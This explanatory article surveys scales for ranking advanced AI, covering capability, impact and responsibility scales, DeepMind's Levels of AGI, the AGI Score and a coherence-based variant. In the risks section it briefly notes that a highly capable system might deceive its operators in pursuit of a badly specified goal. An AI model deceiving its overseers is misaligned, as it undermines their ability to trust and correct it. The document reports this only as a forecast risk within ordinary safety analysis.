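# Levels of Advanced AI: Scales Based on Capability and Scales Based on Impact

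## What a scale of AI levels measures

A scale of AI levels is an ordered set of categories for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually ranging from tools that do one job to systems that outperform every human. Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up such scales, but these scales do not all rank the same thing. The levels show only order, so a Level 4 system ranks above a Level 2 system but cannot be described as twice as advanced.

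A laboratory might build a system that solves problems most specialists cannot, but that only its own staff have used so far. A billion people might use a more modest chatbot to tidy up emails and explain homework. OpenAI counted more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Press.pl's *OpenAI* later gave the company's figure for ChatGPT as about 1.2 billion weekly users.

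Which of the two ranks higher depends on what the scale measures. The laboratory's system is more capable, but the chatbot has had far more effect on society so far. The description above gives too little information to rank them by freedom from human control, because the laboratory's system might need a researcher's approval for every action or might run experiments all night unsupervised.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

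Narrow AI handles one task or a clearly limited set of tasks. A spam filter is narrow no matter how well it works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, meaning roughly those that don't require a body. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms all people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

The definition of AGI is much more disputed than that of narrow AI, so it matters whose definition a writer is using. *Position*, the 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues behind the "Levels of AGI" scale, reviews nine definitions. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people. Software that could do any desk job as well as a typical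 employee, but waited for a person to approve each step, would plausibly meet Legg and Goertzel's definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it would not be highly autonomous and would not outperform typical employees.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two estimates are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms humans at every task ought to be able to do every job.

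Definitions of superintelligence also differ, though less. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every human on a wide range of tasks, by any margin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is stricter about both margin and breadth. As quoted by AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

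### Performance, generality and autonomy

Behind these names are properties that can vary separately.

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Morris and colleagues rate grammar checkers, for example, as at least equal to the 90th percentile of skilled adults. They count only adults who already have the relevant skill, so a test of written English leaves out people who cannot read it.

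Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. A grammar checker cannot plan a week of meals or explain a tax form, whereas a general chatbot will attempt all three tasks, though perhaps each less well than a dedicated tool would. Researchers disagree about how finely to grade generality. Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

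Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. An email program that suggests a reply has little autonomy. The same program has a good deal more if it sends its replies overnight without approval, even though it writes no better. Whoever deploys a system therefore partly decides how autonomous it is. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses but does not determine them, so a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

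### Three kinds of scale and a mixed kind

A capability-based scale defines its levels by what a system can do, usually in comparison with human performance. The levels depend on how well the system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

An impact-based scale defines its levels by the size or kind of change AI brings, or could bring, to society. The best-known impact-based term is transformative AI. According to AISafety.info, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, defines it as AI that has at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

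A responsibility-based scale defines its levels by how people and the system divide control, and often accountability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a scale of autonomy along these lines. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its principal (the person or people it acts for) dictates. At the highest, it performs every task without oversight. The levels in between differ in how closely the principal must watch the system and which decisions still need a human. In a car that steers itself, for example, whether the person in the driving seat must keep watching the road is a separate question from how well the car drives, and it affects who is accountable for a crash.

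Risk thresholds combine capability with impact. A risk threshold is a capability level defined by a specific serious harm it would make possible. A typical example is the ability to help design a chemical weapon. Testers can measure that ability as they would any other, by setting the system tasks, but the reason for singling it out is what somebody could do with it. Reaching the threshold brings duties into force, so it is a kind of trigger, which is a condition in a law, contract or policy that activates duties or rights when it is met.

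A system can cross such a line without being close to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition, and that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore respond to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to general intelligence.

### Potential and realised impact

The words "or could bring" in the definition of an impact-based scale allow it to measure either realised impact, which is the change a system has brought, or potential impact, which is the change it could bring if people deployed it. The laboratory's system from the opening example has almost no realised impact, but its potential impact may be enormous, so a scale that counts potential impact could place it above the chatbot.

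Morris and colleagues define AGI by a system's potential. If AGI meant replacing a certain amount of labour, no system could qualify without being deployed, and laws, ethical objections or social resistance might prevent deployment for reasons unrelated to what the system can do. So they require only a demonstration that the system can perform the tasks.

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from potential to realised impact into three events. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products or workflows. Later, its effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

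The delay can be long. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must follow the same timetable, because software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment.

Capability alone doesn't determine what effects a system has or how quickly they appear. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as technological potential whose consequences depend on organisations, infrastructure, markets and governance. One employer might use a system to support its staff's judgement, while another might use the same system to replace its staff.

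### How existing definitions map onto the three kinds

There are many more terms for advanced AI than the few above. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms. It sorts the definitions into four groups by the feature of AI each one focuses on. The last column of the table below matches these groups with the kinds of scale already described.

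| Group | What defines the system | Example terms | Nearest kind of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | Its form or design | Strong AI, AGI, superintelligence | Capability-based |
| Development | The technical route to it | Whole-brain emulation, seed AI | None |
| Sociotechnical change | Its effect on society | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology | Impact-based |
| Risk | A critical capability in some domain | Autonomous replication, automated AI research | Risk threshold |

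Maas's groups match the two kinds of scale only loosely. His essence group includes systems that have minds or "really think", which most capability-based scales leave out because they measure what a system accomplishes and not how. His risk group extends well beyond weapons and hacking to conscious machines and permanent dictatorship, and most of its terms have no duties attached.

Development-based terms have no scale of their own here, but they still matter to rule-makers. One development-based definition of a "frontier model" depends on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. A rule that uses training compute relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is meant to address.

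Maas's scheme has no group for responsibility-based scales. It includes autonomy under essence, but as a trait of the machine rather than a division of work between the machine and a person.

Definitions of a single term can also fall into different groups. Maas files most definitions of AGI under essence, but he puts OpenAI's, which refers to economically valuable work, under sociotechnical change. Definitions of transformative AI all fall into one group, but they differ on whether the impact must be realised or only potential. One requires AI that "precipitates" a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, so it cannot be applied until that transition happens. Another requires only the "potential" to bring practically irreversible change.

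Maas attributes part of this variety to people's different reasons for defining AI. People who want to build AI need to agree on goals and routes, which essence-based and development-based definitions let them do. For those who study how AI affects the world, definitions based on social change or risk generally work better. Regulators might in principle use any group of definitions, but Maas thinks those that focus on social impacts or capabilities usually work best in practice. An engineer and a legislator may therefore use different scales without disagreeing about the facts.

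### Switch, ladder and matrix

Classifications differ in structure as well as in what they measure. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how organisations classify AI systems for governance and found that each classification followed one of the three models in its title, or a combination of them.

A switch sorts systems into those that meet a definition and those that don't. One example is a definition from the engineering body IEEE, which covers computer-controlled systems that make decisions with some independence and adapt to their context. It excludes software that only arranges information for a human decision-maker and never adapts. A definition of AGI works as a switch when it is used only to decide whether a system has reached AGI.

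A ladder ranks systems on a single scale. In 2018 the German Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels based on how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Systems at the first level have negligible potential for harm and need no special measures. The second level brings transparency duties or monitoring, the third requires approval before use, and the fourth requires a live connection through which supervisors can watch the system constantly. Systems at the fifth level are completely or partially banned. Mökander and colleagues reserve the word "ladder" for levels of risk, but levels of capability or autonomy can be ranked in the same way.

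A matrix grades systems on several dimensions at once. The OECD's 2022 framework covers a system's context of use, data and input, model, and task and output, each with subdivisions. Google DeepMind's scale is a simpler matrix with two dimensions, performance and generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that approach as locating systems within a structured space, with no single threshold for AGI.

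A switch is a ladder with two steps, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. Rule-makers can combine these shapes. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act first used a switch to decide which software counted as AI, then applied a ladder of risk to the software that did.

A matrix can also be reduced to a single scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this for efficacy, an AI agent's power to affect its surroundings. They combine the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in, and give each combination a level from 0 to 5.

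| Degree of control | Simulated environment | Environment reached through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Level 3 includes agents with full command of a simulation, agents with moderate influence over the world through human intermediaries, and agents with slight control of physical machinery. The single number helps an official decide how much oversight each agent needs, but the official cannot tell from it whether an agent is running a video game or part of a factory.

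## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and introduces Google DeepMind's capability-based scale. The scale is a matrix with six levels of performance, numbered 0 to 5, and two columns for generality, one for narrow systems and one for general ones.

Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, wrote a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute soon afterwards. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2024) guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. She hoped a shared scale would let researchers compare models and would give regulators clearer criteria.

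### The six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from their review and built the scale to satisfy them.

1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. A system's level depends on what it accomplishes. It need not think as a person does or be conscious.
2. Focus on generality and performance. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has performance without generality, so it is not an AGI.
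3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but an AGI doesn't need them. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help and working out what other people know or want.
4. Focus on potential, not deployment. A system that demonstrates the required abilities has reached the level, even if nobody has released it.
5. Focus on ecological validity. Tests should resemble things people value doing in real life, including open-ended work that is awkward to score.
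6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Hence the levels.

The second and sixth principles determined the structure of the matrix, and the other four concern how to test where a system belongs in it.

The first principle avoids some old arguments about machine minds. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris accepts that how language models produce their answers and whether they replicate anything humanlike are important scientific questions, but she and her co-authors wanted a practical definition that did not depend on the answers.

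### The matrix

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
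| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

A general system takes the name of its level, so one at Level 3 is an "Expert AGI". The exception is Level 5, which is called artificial superintelligence. Level 4 used to be "Virtuoso", and older articles still call it that. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) renamed it "Exceptional" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* because they thought that word described the level better.

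The comparison group is people without the relevant skill at Level 1, adults with the skill at Levels 2 to 4, and everyone at Level 5. Level 1 therefore covers a wide range of performance. A program that translates Finnish leases into English is at Level 1 whether it does slightly better than someone who knows no Finnish or slightly worse than the median translator.

The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale allows for abilities that no human has. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, outperforms the world's top scientists at a task they can at least attempt. A superintelligence might also decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. People can't do these things, so a machine that could would outperform all of us by definition.

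The last column dates from 2023. Morris noted at the time that the chatbots at Level 1 already performed at Competent or even Expert level on some narrow tasks, and she expected such unevenness to be typical of general systems. Developers have since replaced those models many times, so the column does not cover today's models. The first level with an empty cell, Competent AGI, matches most earlier ideas of AGI, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out.

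All these placements are estimates, and the reasoning behind them can be loose. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But Expert means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing, so this reason doesn't establish that DALL-E 2 belongs at that level.

### Potential, not deployment

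Morris and colleagues' fourth principle excludes realised impact from the definition, because legal, social and ethical barriers to release are not evidence of what the software can do. If one country licensed a diagnostic system and its neighbour banned it, the same software could count as more advanced in the first country under a definition based on deployment.

The principle is also useful in safety testing. Because a level requires only a demonstration, testers can look for dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a sealed environment instead of waiting to see what happens in the world. Morris and colleagues lean towards including these abilities in a test of AGI, but they concede that a public test might help malicious developers train for them.

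The discussion of DALL-E 2 in "Levels of AGI" complicates the argument. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that brought out its best work. Skilled prompt writers even sold their prompts on online marketplaces. The gap between potential and practice came from the product itself, not from a law or social taboo, so it is evidence about the system, at least if "the system" includes the box the user types into.

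Morris and colleagues conclude that tests should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". This fits their fifth principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the fourth if "potential" means the best result anyone can get from a system. The conclusion is compatible with the fourth principle if "potential" means what ordinary users would get from the system if they had access to it. A laboratory can measure that without releasing the system, by recruiting ordinary users and observing what they produce.

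On this reading, a narrower form of the argument still holds. The definition excludes legal and social barriers but includes usability. The drawback is that a level no longer depends only on the underlying model, since a better interface alone could raise a system from Competent to Expert.

The argument also concerns only what a capability level should mean. It gives economists no reason to stop measuring realised impact, since they would learn little from DALL-E 2's level, under either reading, about how many illustrators have lost work.

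### Which tasks count, and how many

The percentiles are nearly enough to rate a narrow system, because there is one task and one group of people to compare it with. Rating a general system also requires a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what proportion a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be required.

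"Levels of AGI" gives differing hints about the proportion. It first says that a system passing "the majority" of a future AGI test at some performance level can be assumed to have the matching generality. Shortly afterwards, it predicts that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. It hesitates to adopt a rule such as 90%.

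A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can affect the overall rating. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted tasks. A system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks, scores between the 50th and 89th percentiles on two, and outperforms only unskilled people on the other two. Let *s*(*L*) be the share of tasks on which the system performs at level *L* or higher, so that *s*(Expert) = 0.6, *s*(Competent) = 0.8 and *s*(Emerging) = 1. If the rule requires a share *q*, the system's overall rating is the highest level *L* for which *s*(*L*) is at least *q*.

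| Share of tasks required | Expert on enough tasks? | Competent on enough tasks? | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | Yes, 6 of 10 | Yes, 8 of 10 | Expert AGI |
| 80% | No | Yes, 8 of 10 | Competent AGI |
| 90% | No | No | Emerging AGI |

All three rows describe the same system. Its developer could announce an Expert AGI under a majority rule, but a 90% rule would put the system at the same level as the chatbots of 2023.

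The choice of tasks affects a system's level as much as the required share does. Suppose the testers split each of the two weak tasks into two skills, and the system is equally weak at all four. The list now has twelve tasks. The system is Expert on six, which is exactly half and no longer a majority, so it drops to Competent without getting worse at anything. A compulsory task could lower its level further. If one of the system's weak tasks is learning a new skill, and the testers require every AGI above Level 1 to be Competent at it, the system is Emerging under any of the three rules.

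Journalists and researchers have raised this problem since the scale appeared. Scientific American noted that the paper didn't specify which tasks, or how many, separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Morris answered that finding the right tasks remained "an active area of research". In the paper, Morris and colleagues say they left this work undone because it is immensely complex and they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. The scale was therefore unfinished in 2023, and anyone applying it to a general system before it is finished has no specified set of tasks to use.

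*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a harsher criticism. It labels the definition "Not Feasible", because no system with finite resources could be strong at so many tasks, and "Not Assessable", because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing list of them. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

Morris and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They agree that nobody can list every task a general intelligence might perform, and propose a "living" test to which people keep adding tasks. They argue that once a system has passed most of the test, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or odd to matter in practice. They also accept that no developer could optimise a system for every use in advance, which is why they want the test to include the ability to learn new skills.

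Morris and colleagues don't require a system to be strong at everything, so the feasibility objection doesn't apply to their proposal. The objection about assessment is stronger. If testers keep adding tasks, a system could lose its level by failing the new ones, and an "Expert AGI" of one year might not be comparable with an "Expert AGI" of the next.

### Compared with which people?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds three unstated choices in any phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Morris and colleagues settle the first for Levels 2 to 4 by specifying skilled adults. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also supports comparing AI with skilled people. Claude and GPT can already do things most people can't, such as winning gold in the maths Olympiad, but he doesn't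 find it very interesting that a machine can beat people picked at random, since employers mostly hire specialists.

Whether the humans in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools, remains open. Morris and colleagues think it may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. As people's tools improve, the 90th percentile can therefore rise, and a system that has not changed may move down the scale.

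Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a test score means the same thing for a machine as for a human. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't cover. She told Scientific American that a model might pass by repeating what it absorbed in training, and that a good score doesn't show it could do what a person with that score could do. The fifth principle, ecological validity, addresses this problem. Testers who give a model a lawyer's actual work don't have to infer from an exam that it can do that work, but someone has to build such tests first.

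### Between narrow and general

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that two columns are too few because forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale runs from zero to five. A system at level zero can't perform any task in any domain. An agent at level one has mastered a single task, and one at level two has mastered a family of closely related tasks. An agent at level three can work in several domains that call for different mental abilities, such as language and logic. An agent at level four can operate across most human cognitive domains, and one at level five can operate across all of them.

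Another scale puts AlphaGo, which plays one board game, at the first level and a Waymo self-driving car at the second. Both would be narrow in DeepMind's matrix. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at the third level, for systems that don't yet cover the majority of domains. Morris and colleagues had already classified ChatGPT as "general".

The finer scale gives no percentile for "Mastery", so it's unclear how well the Waymo car must drive to qualify. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) avoids this problem with a smaller change. It keeps DeepMind's performance levels and adds a "Broad" column, between narrow and general, for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains.

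More columns would reduce the problem of task shares, but the simplest solution is to stop combining the results into one rating. The hypothetical system above is Expert on 60% of the tasks and at least Competent on 80%. Those two figures are more informative than the single rating "Competent", and reporting them doesn't require choosing a pass mark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, takes a similar approach by profiling separate mental abilities, though it compares systems with a representative sample of educated adults rather than with specialists.

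### Risks attached to the levels

Morris and colleagues also predict the risks at each level. They expect most risks from narrow systems at every level, and from AGI below the Expert level, to come from human actions, including accidental and malicious misuse. Emerging and Competent AGIs may also carry out tasks incorrectly. Expert AGI should reduce such errors but is likely to bring economic disruption and job losses as machines become able to replace people in one industry after another.

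"Levels of AGI" predicts that fears of human extinction and similar catastrophes will become most relevant at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A system that outperforms its operators on a wide range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The first country to reach superintelligence might also gain a large military or diplomatic advantage, and international relations could become unstable if systems advance through the levels faster than regulators and diplomats can respond. A separate table lists further risks at different levels of autonomy.

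These forecasts are added to a capability scale and are not part of the definition of any level. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on enough tasks qualifies as an Expert AGI, regardless of its effect on employment. The fourth principle guarantees this separation, since a system can be an Expert AGI even if it never leaves the laboratory or costs more to run than the staff it could replace. Morris and colleagues accept much of this. They describe capabilities as prerequisites for risk and add that the interface, task, setting and user also substantially affect it.

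In DeepMind's later safety work, Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can pinpoint one capability level at which severe harms will emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. If one of the invented system's six strong tasks were breaking into computer networks, the system would be equally dangerous whether the pass mark made it an Expert AGI or an Emerging one. Its overall level would not show the ability that a safety team most needs to know about.

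### How DeepMind has used the levels

Even so, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the scale when setting out DeepMind's approach to preventing harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity. They wanted a concrete kind of system to plan for and chose Exceptional AGI, or Level 4. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it presented the levels as a way to classify systems, assess their potential risks and gauge progress.

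The choice to plan for Level 4 rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, and find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030. They also assume that capabilities won't leap far ahead of the computing power and research that go into them. If so, researchers can prepare for the next few steps and leave more distant ones until there is better evidence. The plan covers chatbots, agents that act on a user's behalf, and AI that does AI research much as people do. It leaves superintelligence for later work, along with the possibility that a system's goals might drift while it reasons.

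The plan covers AI systems up to Level 4. Protections against misuse depend on tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and reaching Level 4 does not itself trigger any safeguards.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), published a year later by another DeepMind team, uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, two levels below the system in the safety plan. It describes Competent AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks, omitting the word "skilled" from the scale's definition. This greatly lowers the standard for a task like programming, since the median adult can do very little of it.

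Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, lies above Level 5. Morris and colleagues compare a system with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. One reason is that an AI system can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say what a fair comparison with one person would be. As a rough picture, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date keeps the human benchmark fixed, since people with later technology could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

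Google DeepMind researchers have used "AGI" for systems at more than one level, and have raised the threshold for superintelligence. Each paper defines its terms, so a careful reader can follow, but a contract or law that referred to "AGI as defined by Google DeepMind" would be ambiguous.

That matters because an AI developer wrote the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a company that defines AGI and profits from the verdict to a firm that writes the safety standard regulating it. The definition may be sound, but the company's interest counts against using it as a public standard. There is little sign that DeepMind favoured itself in the 2023 placements, since it put Google's chatbots at the same level as OpenAI's. The incentive to do so would be stronger if investors or regulators were waiting for a declaration of Expert AGI and the developer could choose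 between a majority rule and a 90% rule. Morris and colleagues call for a process to agree on new test tasks, but they don't specify who would take part or settle disputes.

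## Scoring AI against human abilities

Google DeepMind's 2023 scale did not include a list of tasks. Three later projects each proposed one based on research into human abilities. Psychologists have spent more than a century testing people's mental abilities, so AI evaluators can borrow their categories.

All three projects measure capability, but they report their results differently. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors combine their scores into one percentage, while DeepMind presents a profile of abilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rates AI from 1 to 5 on each of nine scales and then compares those levels with the demands of jobs.

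### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. To identify what such an adult can do, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model behind almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one.

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word lists well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

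Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the middle layer into ten domains, each worth 10% of the AGI Score. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
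| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
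| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 10 points, with 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning, and 1 for adaptation. A grader can test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for adaptation.

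Images and sound account for a third of the 30-point gap between the two models. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could process neither, so it scored zero in both domains.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions that a developer could train a model on. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and graders can reword questions to catch a model that has memorised answers. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders may give the same system different scores.

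The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now historical, and readers can infer little from them about a model released in 2026. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition presents the same two scores. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

An AGI Score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which takes much more than a degree. A score of 57% therefore does not mean 57% of an ordinary person's ability. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include the AGI Score among earlier efforts that lack a robust comparison with human performance.

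A deeper worry is that CHC theory describes how abilities cluster in people. Someone who is strong in one broad ability tends to be strong in the others. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which would be very strange in a person. Melanie Mitchell's objection to bar exam scores therefore applies here too. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing the narrow abilities separately, so they have less to infer.

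They are also strict about workarounds. A chatbot with no long-term memory can seem to have one if somebody puts a project's whole history in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They consider it inefficient and expensive, and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They take a similar view of using a search engine to make up for a model that misremembers facts.

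This approach differs from that of Morris and colleagues, who consider only what a system accomplishes. A user whose chatbot recalls last week's meeting may not care whether it learned about the meeting or reread the notes. Giving GPT-5 a zero is justified only if there are tasks where rereading the notes doesn't work.

### What the total hides

The main objection to the AGI Score is that points are interchangeable. A system with no long-term memory storage can make up the lost points by being good at mathematics and spelling.

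Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, leaving it with a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up domain scores. Their remedy is to publish the ten domain scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change how the AGI Score averages its ten domain scores. The score is an arithmetic mean, which adds the domain scores and divides by ten. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so uneven scores lower the result. For two scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50 and the geometric mean is 30. The harmonic mean, which unevenness lowers further, is 18.

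GPT-5's ten domain scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0, regardless of the other nine.

Neither answer is very satisfactory. An arithmetic mean almost ignores the missing ability, while a geometric mean ignores everything else and can't distinguish GPT-5 from GPT-4. Fourati's solution is to use a whole family of means. For *n* domain scores from s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

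AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It has no value at *p* = 0, where Fourati uses the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as *p* gets close to zero. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the system's single worst score. Fourati then averages AGI(p) over every value of *p* from −1 to 1:

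Coherence score = ½ × ∫ AGI(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total. The geometric mean is 16, but it would be zero if Fourati did not replace every zero with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero in the stricter means. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean, even though GPT-5 had not changed. The coherence score would change much less because it averages over the whole range of means.

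However, the coherence score is very sensitive to whether a grader gives an ability zero or slightly more. If a lenient grader had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for long-term memory storage, its AGI Score would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from zero to about 49 and its coherence score would have doubled to about 48. Fourati would probably accept this, since he wants small gains in the weakest ability to count heavily, and a system with a little memory may well be far more useful than one with none. But the size of the change depends on a human judgement about where "none" ends and "a little" begins.

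The result also depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. Seven of GPT-5's ten domains contain at least one narrow ability with a score of zero. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside the domains, the score for auditory processing falls from 60% to nearly zero, and the score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%. He therefore considers even 24% optimistic.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that its figures are close to scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because the percentages come from tests with unrelated scoring, and a benchmark's designers can lower its scores by choosing harder questions.

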